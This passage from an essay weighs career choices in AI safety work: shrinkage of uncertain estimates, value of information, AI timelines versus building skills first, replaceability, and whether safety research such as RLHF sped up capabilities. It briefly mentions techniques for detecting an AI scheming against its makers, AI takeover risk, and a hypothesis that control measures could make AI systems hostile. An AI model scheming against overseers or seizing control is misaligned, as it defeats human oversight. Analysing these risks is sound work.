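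Cluster thinkers also limit how much weight any uncertain perspective can carry, which Karnofsky calls "sandboxing". If someone gives a weak argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising a cause as global poverty, a cluster thinker gives it no more weight than a weak argument that animal welfare is ten times as promising. For the researcher, a speculative claim about AI could then count in favour of the job, but it could not outweigh everything else she knows about the two offers, however large the claimed benefit.

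Shrinkage can produce a similar limit, provided the error grows with the estimate. In his 2011 post for GiveWell, Karnofsky considers a prior with a standard deviation of 1 and an estimate of X whose error is also X. The corrected value is X/(X² + 1). It peaks at 0.5 when X is 1 and then falls, so an estimate of 100 is corrected to about 0.01.

The researcher's numbers give a slightly higher limit. Her prior has a standard deviation of 5, and her error was one and a half times her estimate. If that ratio always holds, an estimate of 3.3 shrinks to about 1.7, one of 10 to 1.0 and one of 100 to 0.1, and no direct estimate can be worth more than about 1.7 after correction. An opposing indirect effect worth 2 would then always outweigh the direct effect, however large the original estimate. This is about the strongest argument for a general policy of letting indirect effects decide.

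Robert Wiblin raised a serious objection to cluster thinking in the comments on Karnofsky's 2014 post. Someone who believes that only the solar system exists might be comparing a charity that promotes space colonisation with one that doesn't when scientists discover that the universe is 10²² times larger. If the first charity already has the maximum score for importance, the discovery changes nothing, which seems wrong. Wiblin suspected that cluster thinkers fail less often but hugely, because they miss the rare consideration that matters far more than all the others. Nick Beckstead, a former GiveWell employee, gave the example of someone who has several solid but minor reasons for a choice and one uncertain reason to think it could cause a nuclear meltdown. The uncertain reason should be able to outweigh the others.

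Karnofsky disagreed that cluster thinking sacrifices the average outcome for the typical one. He recommended using sequence thinking to generate and explore ideas, and cluster thinking to make the final choice. He accepted that the two methods are equivalent when an expected-value calculation is robust enough.

The objection is especially strong for AI, since much of the case for direct work rests on the size of the possible catastrophe. Shrinkage answers it better than a fixed cap does. If the researcher's estimate is larger because it multiplies together more guesses, its error has probably grown too, and she should discount it heavily. If it is larger because of good measurements, as with the discovery about the universe, the error need not have grown, and the estimate should count for more.

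Karnofsky also supports cluster thinking with the record of successful forecasters, who combine several models. In the forum discussion of *The best cause will disappoint you*, one commenter objected that combining predictions is different from combining decisions. Someone who averages several models and then maximises expected value will still let the model with the most extreme stakes dominate. The objection seems right. The forecasting record gives the researcher a reason to average forecasts of AI timelines, as she did earlier, but not a reason to cap the weight of any argument.

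### When it pays to find out first

Uncertainty reduces the weight of an estimate, but it also increases one indirect effect, the value of information. Suppose that, after every correction, the researcher expects the job to beat the alternative, which we count as worth zero, by a positive amount m. Suppose also that the true advantage is normally distributed around m with standard deviation s, where s measures the uncertainty that remains after correction, not the error in her original estimate.

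If she chooses now, she takes the job and expects m. If she could learn the true advantage first, she would take the job when the advantage is positive and the alternative when it is negative. On average that is worth s·φ(m/s) + m·Φ(m/s). Subtracting m leaves the value of information:

s·φ(m/s) − m·Φ(−m/s)

Here φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the height of the standard bell curve at z, and Φ(z) is the probability that a value drawn from that curve falls below z. Φ(−m/s) is therefore the chance that the job is really the worse choice.

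With m = 1 and s = 1, the value of information is 0.242 − 0.159, or about 0.08. She would choose wrongly only 16% of the time, and the mistake would usually be small. With m = 1 and s = 5, the value of information is 5 × 0.391 − 0.421, or about 1.53. This is more than the job is worth on average, because the job now has a 42% chance of being worse, possibly much worse.

The direct estimate in the threshold example is close to this second case. An estimate of 10 with an error of 15 shrank to 1.0, leaving a standard deviation of 5 × 15/√(25 + 225), or about 4.7. Even a worthless estimate would leave her with no more than the standard deviation of 5 she started with. A bad estimate makes information valuable only if the true values vary a lot, because otherwise she gains little by choosing correctly.

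Information also has to come in time. Suppose that if she studies the question first, she has a 60% chance of getting a complete answer while she can still use it, and otherwise gets nothing. Learning first is then worth 0.6 times the sum of m and the value of information. With m = 1 and s = 1, learning first is worth 0.65, so she should take the job now, which is worth 1. With m = 1 and s = 5, learning first is worth 1.52, so she should do that instead. When m = 1, learning first becomes the better choice once s exceeds about 2.7.

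She can also calculate how likely the answer must be to arrive in time for learning first to be better. That threshold is about 39% with s = 5 and about 92% with s = 1. Someone who is nearly sure that one option is better should rarely wait, even for an answer that will almost certainly arrive.

These calculations assume that she learns nothing from doing the work. If six months in the job would show her whether the existing techniques are useful, she would get some of the direct benefit and some of the information. The value of information then favours starting the job, as long as she can still leave for the doctorate afterwards.

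### How much the models can bear

In both calculations, the researcher has little to base her prior on, yet her choice can change the result. If she raises t for the direct advantage from 5 to just over 6.3, the corrected direct estimate rises above 1.5 and the job comes out ahead. When BeerAdvocate reduced the number of extra reviews, its rankings changed dramatically. In the comments on Karnofsky's 2011 post, David Barry took an estimate of $100 per life saved and assumed that the charity was among the best 5% of its kind. If the middle 95% of those charities spanned a factor of ten in cost-effectiveness, the average was about $260 per life. If they spanned a factor of 10,000, it was about $4,500.

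She can't solve this by looking at how much her estimates vary because, as titotal points out, that variation includes both true differences and errors. A cautious prior isn't always safe either. In *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues (2025) warn that this kind of correction is sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so when people have already selected the best results. In simulations, the 2026 paper of the same title found that shrinking everything towards a fixed value works worse as the true effects grow beyond what the prior assumes.

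But she can't avoid the problem by doing without a prior, because taking an estimate literally is equivalent to using an infinitely wide prior, under which enormous benefits are as plausible as ordinary ones. Karnofsky rejects such "uninformative" priors, since everyone has seen the results of some of their own past actions. He also rejects arbitrary discounts, such as multiplying a rough estimate by 10%, because the discount may have nothing to do with how rough the estimate is. A better response is to try a range of priors. In the example, the doctorate is better for every t from 3 to 6, so someone confident of that range needs no exact figure. If the plausible range includes 8, the model doesn't settle the choice. Some philosophers would then represent her beliefs by a set of priors, a form of imprecise probabilities.

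The shape of the prior matters as well as its width. Extreme values are very rare on a bell curve, but Toby Ord replied in the 2011 comments that the right distribution is quite different in some cases. If a few career choices are vastly more valuable than the rest, the prior has a heavy tail, and the researcher should shrink a very high estimate less.

For example, suppose there is a 10% chance that this choice belongs to a special class in which the true advantage has a standard deviation of 50 instead of 5. An estimate of 10 with an error of 15 then shrinks to about 1.3 instead of 1.0, and the doctorate is still the better choice. But an estimate of 50 with the same error shrinks to about 36, compared with 5 under the original prior, because such a high estimate is evidence that the choice is in the special class. People who think that work on AI risk might be thousands of times more valuable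 than most work are relying on a heavy-tailed prior like this one.

The best reply is that a heavy-tailed prior supports a large estimate only if errors of that size are much rarer than true values of that size. For most claims about how much one person's work affects AI, nobody has the records to check this. An estimate of 50 with an error of 75 shrinks to about 1.6 even under the heavy-tailed prior, and heavy-tailed errors would call for still more shrinkage, as titotal notes. The researcher should therefore ask how the person who gave the high estimate arrived at it.

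Another problem is that the researcher corrected the direct and indirect estimates separately, although an error about the same unknown may affect both. In the first section's example, the job was directly better than the doctorate by 9 if AI arrived early and worse by 3 if it arrived late, and the training from the doctorate was worth 1 only if AI arrived late. If she raises the chance of early arrival from 30% to 40%, the job's expected direct advantage rises from 0.6 to 1.8, and the expected value of the training falls from 0.7 to 0.6.

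She can handle this by estimating both effects separately for early and late arrival, correcting the estimates within each case, and only then applying her probabilities. Shared errors can be harmless. If she overrates the importance of all AI work by the same amount, the error cancels out when she compares the two offers. Arguments, like forecasts, count for more when they are independent, and Karnofsky gives most weight to conclusions supported by lines of analysis that are as unrelated as possible.

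The value-of-information calculation assumed that she would get a complete answer or none, but some uncertainty won't go away before the choice matters. For example, she may not find out how strongly AI speeds up AI research until it has already happened. GiveWell similarly says that in sequence thinking, the few quantities that most affect the result are often the hardest to learn about.

A partial answer also has value, which she can estimate by replacing s in the formula with the standard deviation of the part she would learn. Suppose again that m = 1 and s = 5, but that the study would remove only half of the variance. The replacement for s is then 5 × √0.5, or about 3.5, and the value of information falls from 1.53 to 0.97. With a 60% chance of finishing in time, learning first is worth about 1.18, still more than the value of 1 from taking the job now. If the study would remove only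 a tenth of the variance, the value of information is 0.25 and learning first is worth 0.75, so she should take the job now.

She should therefore choose which questions to investigate by how much she could learn in time, and not only by how uncertain she is. She could learn a good deal about whether she is suited to a doctorate from a few months of trial research. If she spent those months refining her forecast of transformative AI instead, she might remain about as unsure as the experts who have already spent years on it.

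## When is it worth building skills or institutions first if AI may arrive soon?

Trial research would take the researcher only a few months, but the doctorate takes years. The main indirect reason to do the doctorate is career capital, which is worth little if AI transforms the world before she can use it. She needs to know how much more she would have to achieve later to make up for the delay.

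### The case for building first

Ord argued in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (July 2014) that an hour of work can be worth far more in one decade than in another. Early work has one big disadvantage, which he calls nearsightedness. Someone might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then find that regulation mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

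Other effects favour an early start. Correcting a whole field's direction helps more the sooner it happens, and a person who trains at 25 has longer to use the training than one who trains at 45. Money and movements grow, and Ord thought that an hour spent building a movement early could well produce a hundred hours of work later. Some research also has to go through many stages in order, so adding people at the end cannot speed it up, though he was least certain how much this mattered.

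Money, influence and committed supporters lose less of their value to nearsightedness, because people can direct them at whatever problem turns out to matter. Ord therefore recommended putting more effort into building these resources over the next decade and leaving more of the research on specific risks until later. He thought it plausible that such research was worth less than a tenth as much if done in 2014 as it would be if done later.

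That decade is over, and less time remains to prepare. Ord relied on a survey of 174 experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, then 26 years away. His own median for transformative AI is now 2038, about 12 years away.

Around 2016, the careers organisation 80,000 Hours published a short call for people to work on AI. Its co-founder Benjamin Todd instead kept building the effective altruism movement, which encourages people to do as much good as they can. The work suited his skills, and the movement's members could switch causes if AI turned out not to be the most pressing one. He now almost wishes he had followed the call, because many who did are senior figures in nonprofits, safety teams and governments. Their careers show that direct work can build career capital as well as any preparation for it. But because Todd is describing the people who succeeded,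 we can't infer what an average person could have expected.

### What an early arrival costs

In *Your Biggest Lever*, an interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Todd says that someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive will make up for that year after roughly four or five years. He concludes that the year is worth it even for someone with a five-year horizon. This is slightly too optimistic if the person does nothing useful while training. Four years at 1.2 times their usual output produce 4.8 years' worth of work, less than the five they would have produced without training. They would break even six years after starting the training.

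More generally, preparation that lasts d years and raises later output by a fraction g breaks even after d(1 + g)/g years, so short preparation breaks even much sooner. Qureshi (2026), in *Benjamin Todd on why we’re updating our career advice*, summarises Todd's plan for moving into AI risk work within months, through introductory reading, a course, conversations with possible employers and a portfolio project. If three months of this made someone 20% more effective, they would break even after 18 months. Such a plan makes sense on almost any timeline, and the decision is hard mainly when preparation takes years.

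One of these is writing a book. In his essay for Forethought, Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have real impact, because the author has to plan it, find a publisher, write it, wait for publication and then allow at least another year for enough people to read it. He gives a one-in-five chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time, so the book keeps about 80% of the expected value he would otherwise have given it. After publishing *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, Ord thought there was no time for another, but he now believes he gave this argument too much weight.

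On his figures, a book is better than a quick project if a book that arrives in time would be worth more than 1.25 times as much. That threshold rises to 2 times if the chance of transformative AI within five years is 50%, and to 5 times if the chance is 80%.

The 80% figure is calculated as if all the book's effects came at the five-year mark. If they are instead spread evenly over the following ten years, and the chance of AI arriving, given that it hasn't already, is the same each year, the book keeps about 65% of its value and has to be worth about 1.55 times as much as the quick project. The book keeps more of its value if some of its effects last beyond the arrival of transformative AI.

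Direct work is worth more while AI safety and governance are still neglected, so the book also has to be worth more to justify choosing it. Ord thinks this sometimes matters more than the risk of finishing too late. For example, if neglect makes the quick project worth 50% more, the book has to be worth almost 1.9 times what the project would otherwise be worth.

Taking both points into account, Ord guesses that if someone's best option would take five to ten years to produce results, it would still be the best about half the time. He reasons that a person's best option is often several times better than their second best. He has no data on how often the gap is that large, and the guess depends on his own timelines. Someone who expects AI sooner should expect slow projects to remain the best option less often.

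Ord makes a stronger claim in an interview. Wiblin (2026) summarises it in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, saying that the risk of an early arrival might cut the expected value of a project that takes five years by a fifth or even a half, but that this hardly matters if the project would otherwise have 10 or 100 times the impact. The arithmetic is right. Without the neglect bonus, a project worth ten times the alternative remains better until the chance that AI arrives first exceeds 90%.

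It is much less clear how many people have such a project. Ord's own example is Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate to effective charities. He launched it with the philosopher Will MacAskill in 2009, and more than 10,000 people have joined. Ord estimates that it has had thousands of times the impact he would have had alone. But he is judging a success in hindsight, and someone deciding whether to found an organisation also has to count the attempts that fail. If one attempt in twenty has 100 times the impact of the alternative and the others achieve nothing, founding has only five times the impact on average, and it stops being worth it once the chance of AI arriving early exceeds 80%.

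### Weighting years by the decisions made in them

A single arrival date for AI is a poor guide to when a person's work will matter, because people will make important decisions about AI both before and after it. *Timelines to what?*, from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), proposes asking when people will make the decisions that most affect how AI turns out. A person weights each period by the importance of its decisions, then adjusts that weight for her leverage, meaning how much her work could affect them. The result is a "DIAL distribution", short for "decision importance, adjusted for leverage".

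The proposal's example is a master's degree in public policy that runs from January 2027 to December 2028. The degree raises the student's yearly impact by 40% until the end of 2036 and makes no difference after that. If she assumes that transformative AI will arrive at the end of 2033 and that nothing afterwards counts, she would have the same total impact by working seven years without the degree as by working five years with it at 1.4 times the yearly impact.

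The decision weights come from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. They fall later than his forecasts of AI capabilities, which give a 25% chance that AI research will be fully automated by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031.

| Years | Decision weight | Leverage | Adjusted weight | Effect of the degree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% | No impact while studying |
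| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% | 40% more impact |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% | 40% more impact |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% | None |

Before the leverage adjustment, the student gives up 15 points and gains 18 (40% of 45), so the degree is slightly better. After the adjustment, she gives up 44 points and gains only about 17, so she should start work straight away.

Work may have higher leverage before 2029 because fewer people will be working on the problem if the important decisions come early, and because the near future is easier to predict. But the factors of 3 and 1/3 are crude. Coefficient Giving's author took them from the median answers to a slightly different question in a 2024 internal survey, and admits they could be completely wrong.

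Much smaller factors would give the same result. The degree is the worse choice if leverage before 2029 is more than 1.2 times as high as in 2029–2036. Even without any difference in leverage, moving just over three points of decision weight from after 2036 to before 2029 would reverse the choice. The low leverage after 2036 doesn't affect the result, since the degree has no effect by then.

If the student has no impact while studying, the degree is the worse choice once more than about 29% (0.4/1.4) of the weight up to 2036 falls in those two years. That share is 25% under Greenblatt's unadjusted weights and 50% under the adjusted ones. The threshold rises with the size of the boost. It is 17% for preparation that adds 20% to yearly impact, 50% for preparation that doubles it, and 90% for preparation that multiplies it by ten. With the adjusted weights, the degree would therefore have to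 double the student's impact to break even. A 40% boost would also break even if she kept up 60% of her normal impact while studying, perhaps by working part-time.

The kind of preparation also matters. Coefficient Giving points out that a master's degree is fairly flexible, since it remains useful if the decisive years come later than expected. Research on a problem that will arise only on long timelines is more exposed to what Ord called nearsightedness, because the researcher has to guess what AI development will look like by then.

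### How much depends on the assumed payoff

A first-year university student has posted a calculation that strongly favours building first. It compares a sprint into technical AI safety research with a slower path of study and perhaps field-building, and treats short and medium timelines as equally likely. The student values the sprint at 5 units of impact on short timelines and 2 on medium ones, and the slower path at 0 on short timelines and 50 on medium ones. The expected values are 3.5 for the sprint and 25 for the slower path, which remains better until the chance of short timelines reaches about 91%.

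This result seems robust almost entirely because the slower path is valued at 50 on medium timelines, a number the post admits the student made up. With that value, the slower path wins unless short timelines are more than 91% likely, and few people are 91% sure of anything about AI timelines. If the value is M instead, the break-even chance of short timelines is (M − 2)/(M + 3).

| Slower path on medium timelines | Sprint is better if the chance of short timelines exceeds |
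|---|---|
| 50 | 91% |
| 20 | 78% |
| 10 | 62% |
| 7 | 50% |
| 4 | 29% |

If short and long timelines are equally likely, the slower path is better only if it is worth more than 7. The comparison also depends on the sprint's payoff. If work on short timelines has three times the leverage, making the sprint worth 15 instead of 5, a slower path worth 10 is the worse choice once the chance of short timelines exceeds 35%.

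The same is true of the researcher's two offers. The earlier comparison assumed that training added one extra unit of value, and the offers tied at a 31% chance of early arrival. If training instead doubled the doctorate's value from 5 to 10 when AI arrives late, they would tie at 47%. She would then choose the doctorate at Lifland and colleagues' lowest figure, 35%, but still take the job at their highest, 65%.

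Todd gives the best support for a very large payoff in the 80,000 Hours interview. He says a person who has spent ten years working up to an influential position in government might be able to help 10 or 100 times as much as a new graduate. But not everyone who spends ten years in government becomes influential, so the average gain must be smaller. Someone who starts now would also reach her influential position in about 2036, too late for Todd's own middle scenario, in which companies automate AI research in the early 2030s. To justify the student's 50, she would have to achieve a similar gain in about half the time.

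Todd suggests that a person's best year for impact is where two curves cross, one for her rising ability to help and one for her falling leverage. But the crossing point depends on how each curve is scaled, so it is safer to compare yearly percentage changes. Suppose someone will make most of her contribution in one push, and waiting a year reduces its value by 20%, through lower leverage and the risk that AI arrives first. She should wait only if her ability will grow by more than 25% in that year, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. A graduate improving by 40% a year should therefore keep learning, while an established official improving by 5% should act now.

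### Hedging towards early arrival

Some researchers think people should prepare for AI arriving early more than its probability alone would suggest. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that the world may be investing too little in scenarios where AI comes soon, even if they are relatively unlikely, because nobody will be able to address them later. If AI comes late, many more people will have worked on the problem by then, so each extra person will usually add less.

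Suppose there is a 20% chance that AI arrives early, that 100 people will have worked on the problem if it does, and that 1,000 will have if it arrives late. Suppose also that the value of one more person is inversely proportional to the number who work on the problem. One more person is then worth 0.2/100 in the early case and 0.8/1,000 in the late case, so preparing for early arrival is worth 2.5 times as much, even though early arrival is only a quarter as likely. If only 400 people will have worked on the problem by the late date, the two are worth the same.

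Forethought reports that the effective altruism community has historically grown by 10–25% a year. At those rates, it would be 2.1 to 6 times as large in 2035 as in 2027, so its growth could be above or below the break-even factor of four. Governments and companies will probably add people too, which strengthens the case for early work.

The illustration also leaves out people who use the time to recruit others. If one person's work now brings in three people who would later prepare for late arrival, that work is worth 3 × 0.8/1,000, slightly more than if she prepared for early arrival herself. Recruiting would be worth far more under Ord's estimate that each hour of movement-building produces a hundred later hours, but he made that estimate when the movement was much smaller, and he expected growth to level off once the most interested people had joined.

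Delaney's *What timelines to act on* gives another reason to hedge. People who prepare for AI to arrive early can change their plans if it comes late, but those who prepare for a late arrival cannot make up the lost time if it comes early. Delaney acknowledges exceptions such as community-building, which nobody can rush at the end. Which arrival to prepare for also depends on how likely catastrophe is. If it is unlikely overall, most of the risk probably comes from unusually early arrival, so people should concentrate on that. If it is very likely, the best hope may be a late arrival, and people should concentrate on using the extra time well.

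Delaney tentatively suggests acting on the 30th percentile of one's timelines, the date by which one thinks AI has a 30% chance of arriving. Ord gives a 20% chance within five years and a 50% chance within about twelve, so his 30th percentile is roughly seven years away. At that horizon, the two-year master's degree breaks even. In the Kokotajlo forecast that Ord discusses, the 30th percentile is only about two years away, when the student would have only just graduated.

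Whether someone should hedge also depends on what they can do. Forethought finds that preventing an AI takeover would be worth about 30–50% more if companies fully automate AI research by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because extreme concentration of power is more likely on the shorter timeline. People who want to reduce takeover risk should therefore focus on 2027 only if they can reduce the risk by at least 30–50% more in the 2027 scenario. Forethought thinks that experienced researchers and policymakers who can start immediately may well meet that condition, but that funders should aim closer to 2035 because it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars well quickly. It warns that its estimates are so rough that it could have ranked the two scenarios the other way on a different day.

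Ord agrees that governments and academics should do more to hedge against early arrival. But he thinks people already working on making AI go well hedge heavily, and he worries that they may in effect be betting on early arrival. According to Wiblin, Ord also thinks fear of regret distorts the choice. A person who spends four years on a project that AI then makes obsolete will feel foolish, even though the project may still have been the best choice given what she knew, while people who passed up a ten-year career in government will rarely find out what they missed.

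### Should timelines decide whether to do a doctorate?

One careers adviser argued in 2023 that people should think much more about how well a particular doctorate suits them than about AI timelines. The adviser cited a Metaculus forecast that gave a 41% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) was more than six years away and a 9% chance that it had already arrived. If it had not, someone who delayed six years for a doctorate had a 41/91, or 45%, chance of finishing before AGI arrived. The delay would be worthwhile if it made her a bit more than twice as effective, even if only her work before AGI counted.

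The adviser added that the six years of a doctorate are not all delay, because doctoral students produce research, and some have done important work on AI safety before graduating. Some careers require the degree, so a person who skips it takes a different path instead of starting the same one sooner. But if AI arrives soon, it will probably come from systems like the current ones, which are harder to study at a university than at a company. The adviser also thought it was a mistake to start a doctorate before checking whether one could get the intended job without it.

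One commenter agreed that fit matters but objected that timelines do too. The commenter argued that if AI is likely to come sooner, fewer people should do doctorates, so only those especially well suited to one should still start. The adviser doubted that the ideal number of people doing doctorates had changed that much.

Current forecasts suggest that the commenter is right, at least for people who are undecided. Ord's forecast gives roughly a 76% chance that AI will not arrive within six years, so a doctorate has to make someone about 1.3 times as effective to be worthwhile, if she achieves nothing while studying. The Kokotajlo forecast that Ord discusses gives a 63% chance that AI will arrive by January 2033, so the doctorate would have to make her about 2.7 times as effective. Kokotajlo's more recent forecasts would require even more. The gain may be large enough on either forecast for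 someone who would thrive in research and needs the degree for the job she wants. But for someone who expects to become only twice as effective, the doctorate is worthwhile on Ord's forecast and not on Kokotajlo's.

Her forecast may also change long before she finishes. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, recalls that by the time he published a video about why many experts' timelines had become longer, a shift in the opposite direction was well underway. If she started or quit a doctorate at each such shift, she would never finish one. But as she progresses, it takes a bigger change to justify leaving. If the degree will double her effectiveness and an unfinished degree is worth nothing, she should start only if the chance that AI arrives within six years is below 50%. After three years, she should leave only if the chance that it arrives within the next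 three is above 50%.

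## How does one person's choice of work affect others, and how well can this be known?

The researcher can watch her own skills grow, and she can leave a doctorate that is going badly. Her effects on other people are harder to track because she doesn't see most of them. If she takes the job, another applicant has to do something else, her employer benefits from her reputation, and some of her friends may conclude that AI is closer than they thought. Together, these effects could matter more than the work itself.

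### Who would otherwise do the job

Replaceability is the extent to which someone else would have achieved the same thing. Suppose the runner-up would do the job 70% as well as she would. In the first section's table, the job is worth 10 if AI arrives early and 2 if it arrives late, so she adds only 3 or 0.6 by taking it. The two offers then tie at a 69% chance of early arrival instead of 25%.

That exaggerates how replaceable she is, because the runner-up will find other work. If that work is worth half what he would have achieved in the job, she can add 3.5 or 0.7 to her total, and the tie drops to 40%. Somebody else may also be waiting for the doctoral place, which would lower the tie further. She can partly check these guesses, since an employer may tell her how close the second candidate came.

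People also use replaceability to defend work that might do harm. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, did so in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, a podcast interview from July 2025. He expects that if everyone who shared his fears about AI stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome slower progress in itself but thinks the withdrawal would do harm overall.

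This is a guess about what other people would do, and Karnofsky has a large financial stake in Anthropic because his wife is a co-founder. The argument, if it holds, also applies to safety work. If another engineer would soon have made the same improvement to a model, another safety researcher might soon have had the same idea for controlling it.

### How the effects reach other people

A method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably also makes the system easier to sell, so safety research can speed up the development of AI capabilities. Training programmes and publicity can have the same effect, because some of the people they attract will go on to build AI.

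A well-known safety researcher who joins an AI company may lead customers, regulators and job applicants to trust the company more, even if the researcher has no say over what it releases.

Research also influences colleagues and governments. Karnofsky gives the example of a new technique for detecting whether an AI system is scheming against its makers. It might excite people so much that they drop another approach that would have worked, or wrongly convince them that they have solved the problem. He has also heard many stories of people who do excellent safety work but annoy someone whose support matters.

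Karnofsky argues that annoying people is a bigger risk in AI than in global health, because nearly everyone in global health wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, while whatever someone is trying to do in AI, some coalition is trying to do the opposite. A campaign can therefore polarise people against its own cause. So far, American voters don't seem to have divided by party over AI safety rules. After the November 2026 elections, Wiblin reported in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep these rules even if they slow development. But President Trump strongly opposes binding rules, and voters may start to follow their parties once Congress has a major bill to fight over.

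The effect Anthropic relies on most is a change in norms. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts a responsible practice and its competitors copy it. He asks job candidates who choose Anthropic because of one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

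Amodei is describing his own company's success, and he admits that being ahead also accelerates the whole field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi objects that competitors copy Anthropic's race to superintelligence as well as its safety practices. He also worries that some job candidates praise a practice mainly to fit in at Anthropic, which would give other companies a false impression of what attracts staff.

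### Safety concerns and the founding of the AI companies

People worried about AI safety helped create all three companies that have led the field. Shane Legg had written about the dangers of superintelligent machines before he, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. Legg and Hassabis met Peter Thiel, one of their first investors, through a conference run by the Singularity Institute, an early AI safety organisation. Jaan Tallinn, a major funder of AI safety work, also invested early in DeepMind and later led Anthropic's first funding round.

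In May 2015, Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. They and others announced OpenAI that December. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Singularity Institute and has long warned that AI could kill everyone. In 2023, Altman credited him with helping DeepMind get funding and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI.

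Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI to found Anthropic in 2021. He says they believed that the whole industry could pose less risk with a careful company in it than without one.

The founders' motives and the investors' money are on record, so the influence is documented, but we can't tell from this what would have happened otherwise. Google already had a large AI research group before it bought DeepMind in 2014, and Google researchers, not OpenAI's, invented the transformer in 2017. Without the three companies, large language models would probably still have appeared, though perhaps years later or under the control of people who worried less about safety. Nobody can say how much either change would have mattered.

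The founders' intentions are also a poor guide to what their companies did later. At least some early investors in Anthropic got the impression that it had committed not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities. It held back at first, at some cost, but has since become one of the companies leading that advance.

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI, mentioned earlier as a possible case of serious harm, is better documented. In 2017 the foundation awarded OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky, who then ran the foundation, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, which would give it some influence over OpenAI's approach to safety and governance, and less from the money itself.

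OpenAI had existed for over a year before the grant, so the grant could not have established it. The grant was a sizeable share of the donations OpenAI received as a nonprofit, perhaps a fifth, but Microsoft invested over thirty times the grant's amount in 2019. The grant's size and stated purpose are not enough to judge its effect. That would also require knowing whether OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and what the board would have done without Karnofsky, who left it in 2021.

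### Did learning from human feedback speed up AI?

The best-known dispute over speeding up AI capabilities concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers from an AI model, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and developers train the first model to give answers that the second rates highly. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, many of them working on safety, published an influential version in 2017. They wanted to teach AI systems goals that nobody knows how to write as a formula, and showed that a simulated robot could learn to backflip from about 900 human comparisons.

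In 2022 OpenAI applied the method to its language models. Its paid raters preferred answers from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. ChatGPT, which OpenAI also trained this way, came out that November and set off a commercial boom.

Safety researchers developed a method that OpenAI used in ChatGPT, its most successful product. Whether they sped up AI depends on what OpenAI would have done without it. Christiano argued in 2023 that other methods, such as training on examples of good answers, worked nearly as well, and that companies would have fixed the models' most obvious faults anyway. He added that any delay would have left companies with a backlog of easy improvements to make later. Critics replied that ChatGPT had attracted huge investments and started a race between companies, so even a short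 delay would have been valuable.

The experiments compare models with and without human feedback, so they cannot settle the dispute, which is about how soon someone would have found a substitute and how investors would have behaved until then. But the 2022 result makes it hard to argue that the method had no commercial value.

### Karnofsky's odds

Wiblin asked Karnofsky whether someone can be reasonably confident that a safety project is beneficial, with perhaps a 60% chance that it is positive and a 40% chance that it is neutral or harmful, or whether the odds are more like 51/49. Karnofsky answered that he tends to think they are "worse than 51/49", and that they will get closer to 50/50 as people learn about the considerations they missed.

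Brinkman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Even Experts Don't Know What to Do About AI Risk*, restate this as a 49% chance that Karnofsky's actions are making things worse. They say in a footnote that they are paraphrasing, but the transcript doesn't support that number. Wiblin's 49% included projects that make no difference, which he thought was by far the most likely result. Karnofsky was also considering effects on the whole long-run future. For someone who cares about a smaller range of effects, Karnofsky would probably accept 60/40.

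The paraphrase does capture the extent of his doubt. Later in the interview, Karnofsky says that most things that touch AI policy have a chance "approaching 50%" of being negative, and that most work on AI has some effect on policy. This is sign uncertainty, which means not knowing whether an action does more good than harm. His figures are impressions from experience and aren't derived from a count of past projects.

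If a project is equally likely to help or harm by the same amount, its expected value is zero. If the chance of helping is 51%, its expected value is 2% of that amount, and at 60% it is 20%. Near-even odds therefore greatly reduce the value of the work, but they don't make it worthless, particularly if the possible gain is larger than the possible loss. With a 51% chance of gaining 10 units and a 49% chance of losing 5, the expected value is 2.65 units.

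Wiblin objected that doubling the number of people working on every kind of AI safety would surely have more than a 51% chance of making things better. Karnofsky agreed, because random errors tend to cancel out in a larger group. For example, if 10,000 people each independently have a 51% chance of doing one unit of good and a 49% chance of doing one unit of harm, the group has about a 98% chance of doing more good than harm.

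But people in a small field don't make independent errors, because they read the same arguments and often rely on the same forecasts. If the correlation between any two people's results is just 0.01, the chance that the group does more good than harm falls to about 58%, and adding more people hardly raises it. The researcher can't rely on the size of the field to correct its mistakes, so she may improve the odds more by working on an approach that depends on different assumptions.

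### Ways safety work could backfire

In 2026 a member of the effective altruism community listed ways that AI safety work could do harm. The author takes these risks seriously but does not estimate how likely they are, so each is a hypothesis. The table shows most of them, with the evidence that would help test each one.

| Hypothesis | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| Badly designed rules concentrate power or make war between great powers more likely | The effects of comparable rules, though often too late |
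| Activists turn more people against the cause than they win over | Opinion polls before and after a campaign |
| Preventing an AI takeover makes a takeover by humans more likely, which might be worse | Very little before the event |
| Attempts to control AI systems make them hostile to people | Experiments on models trained with and without such controls |
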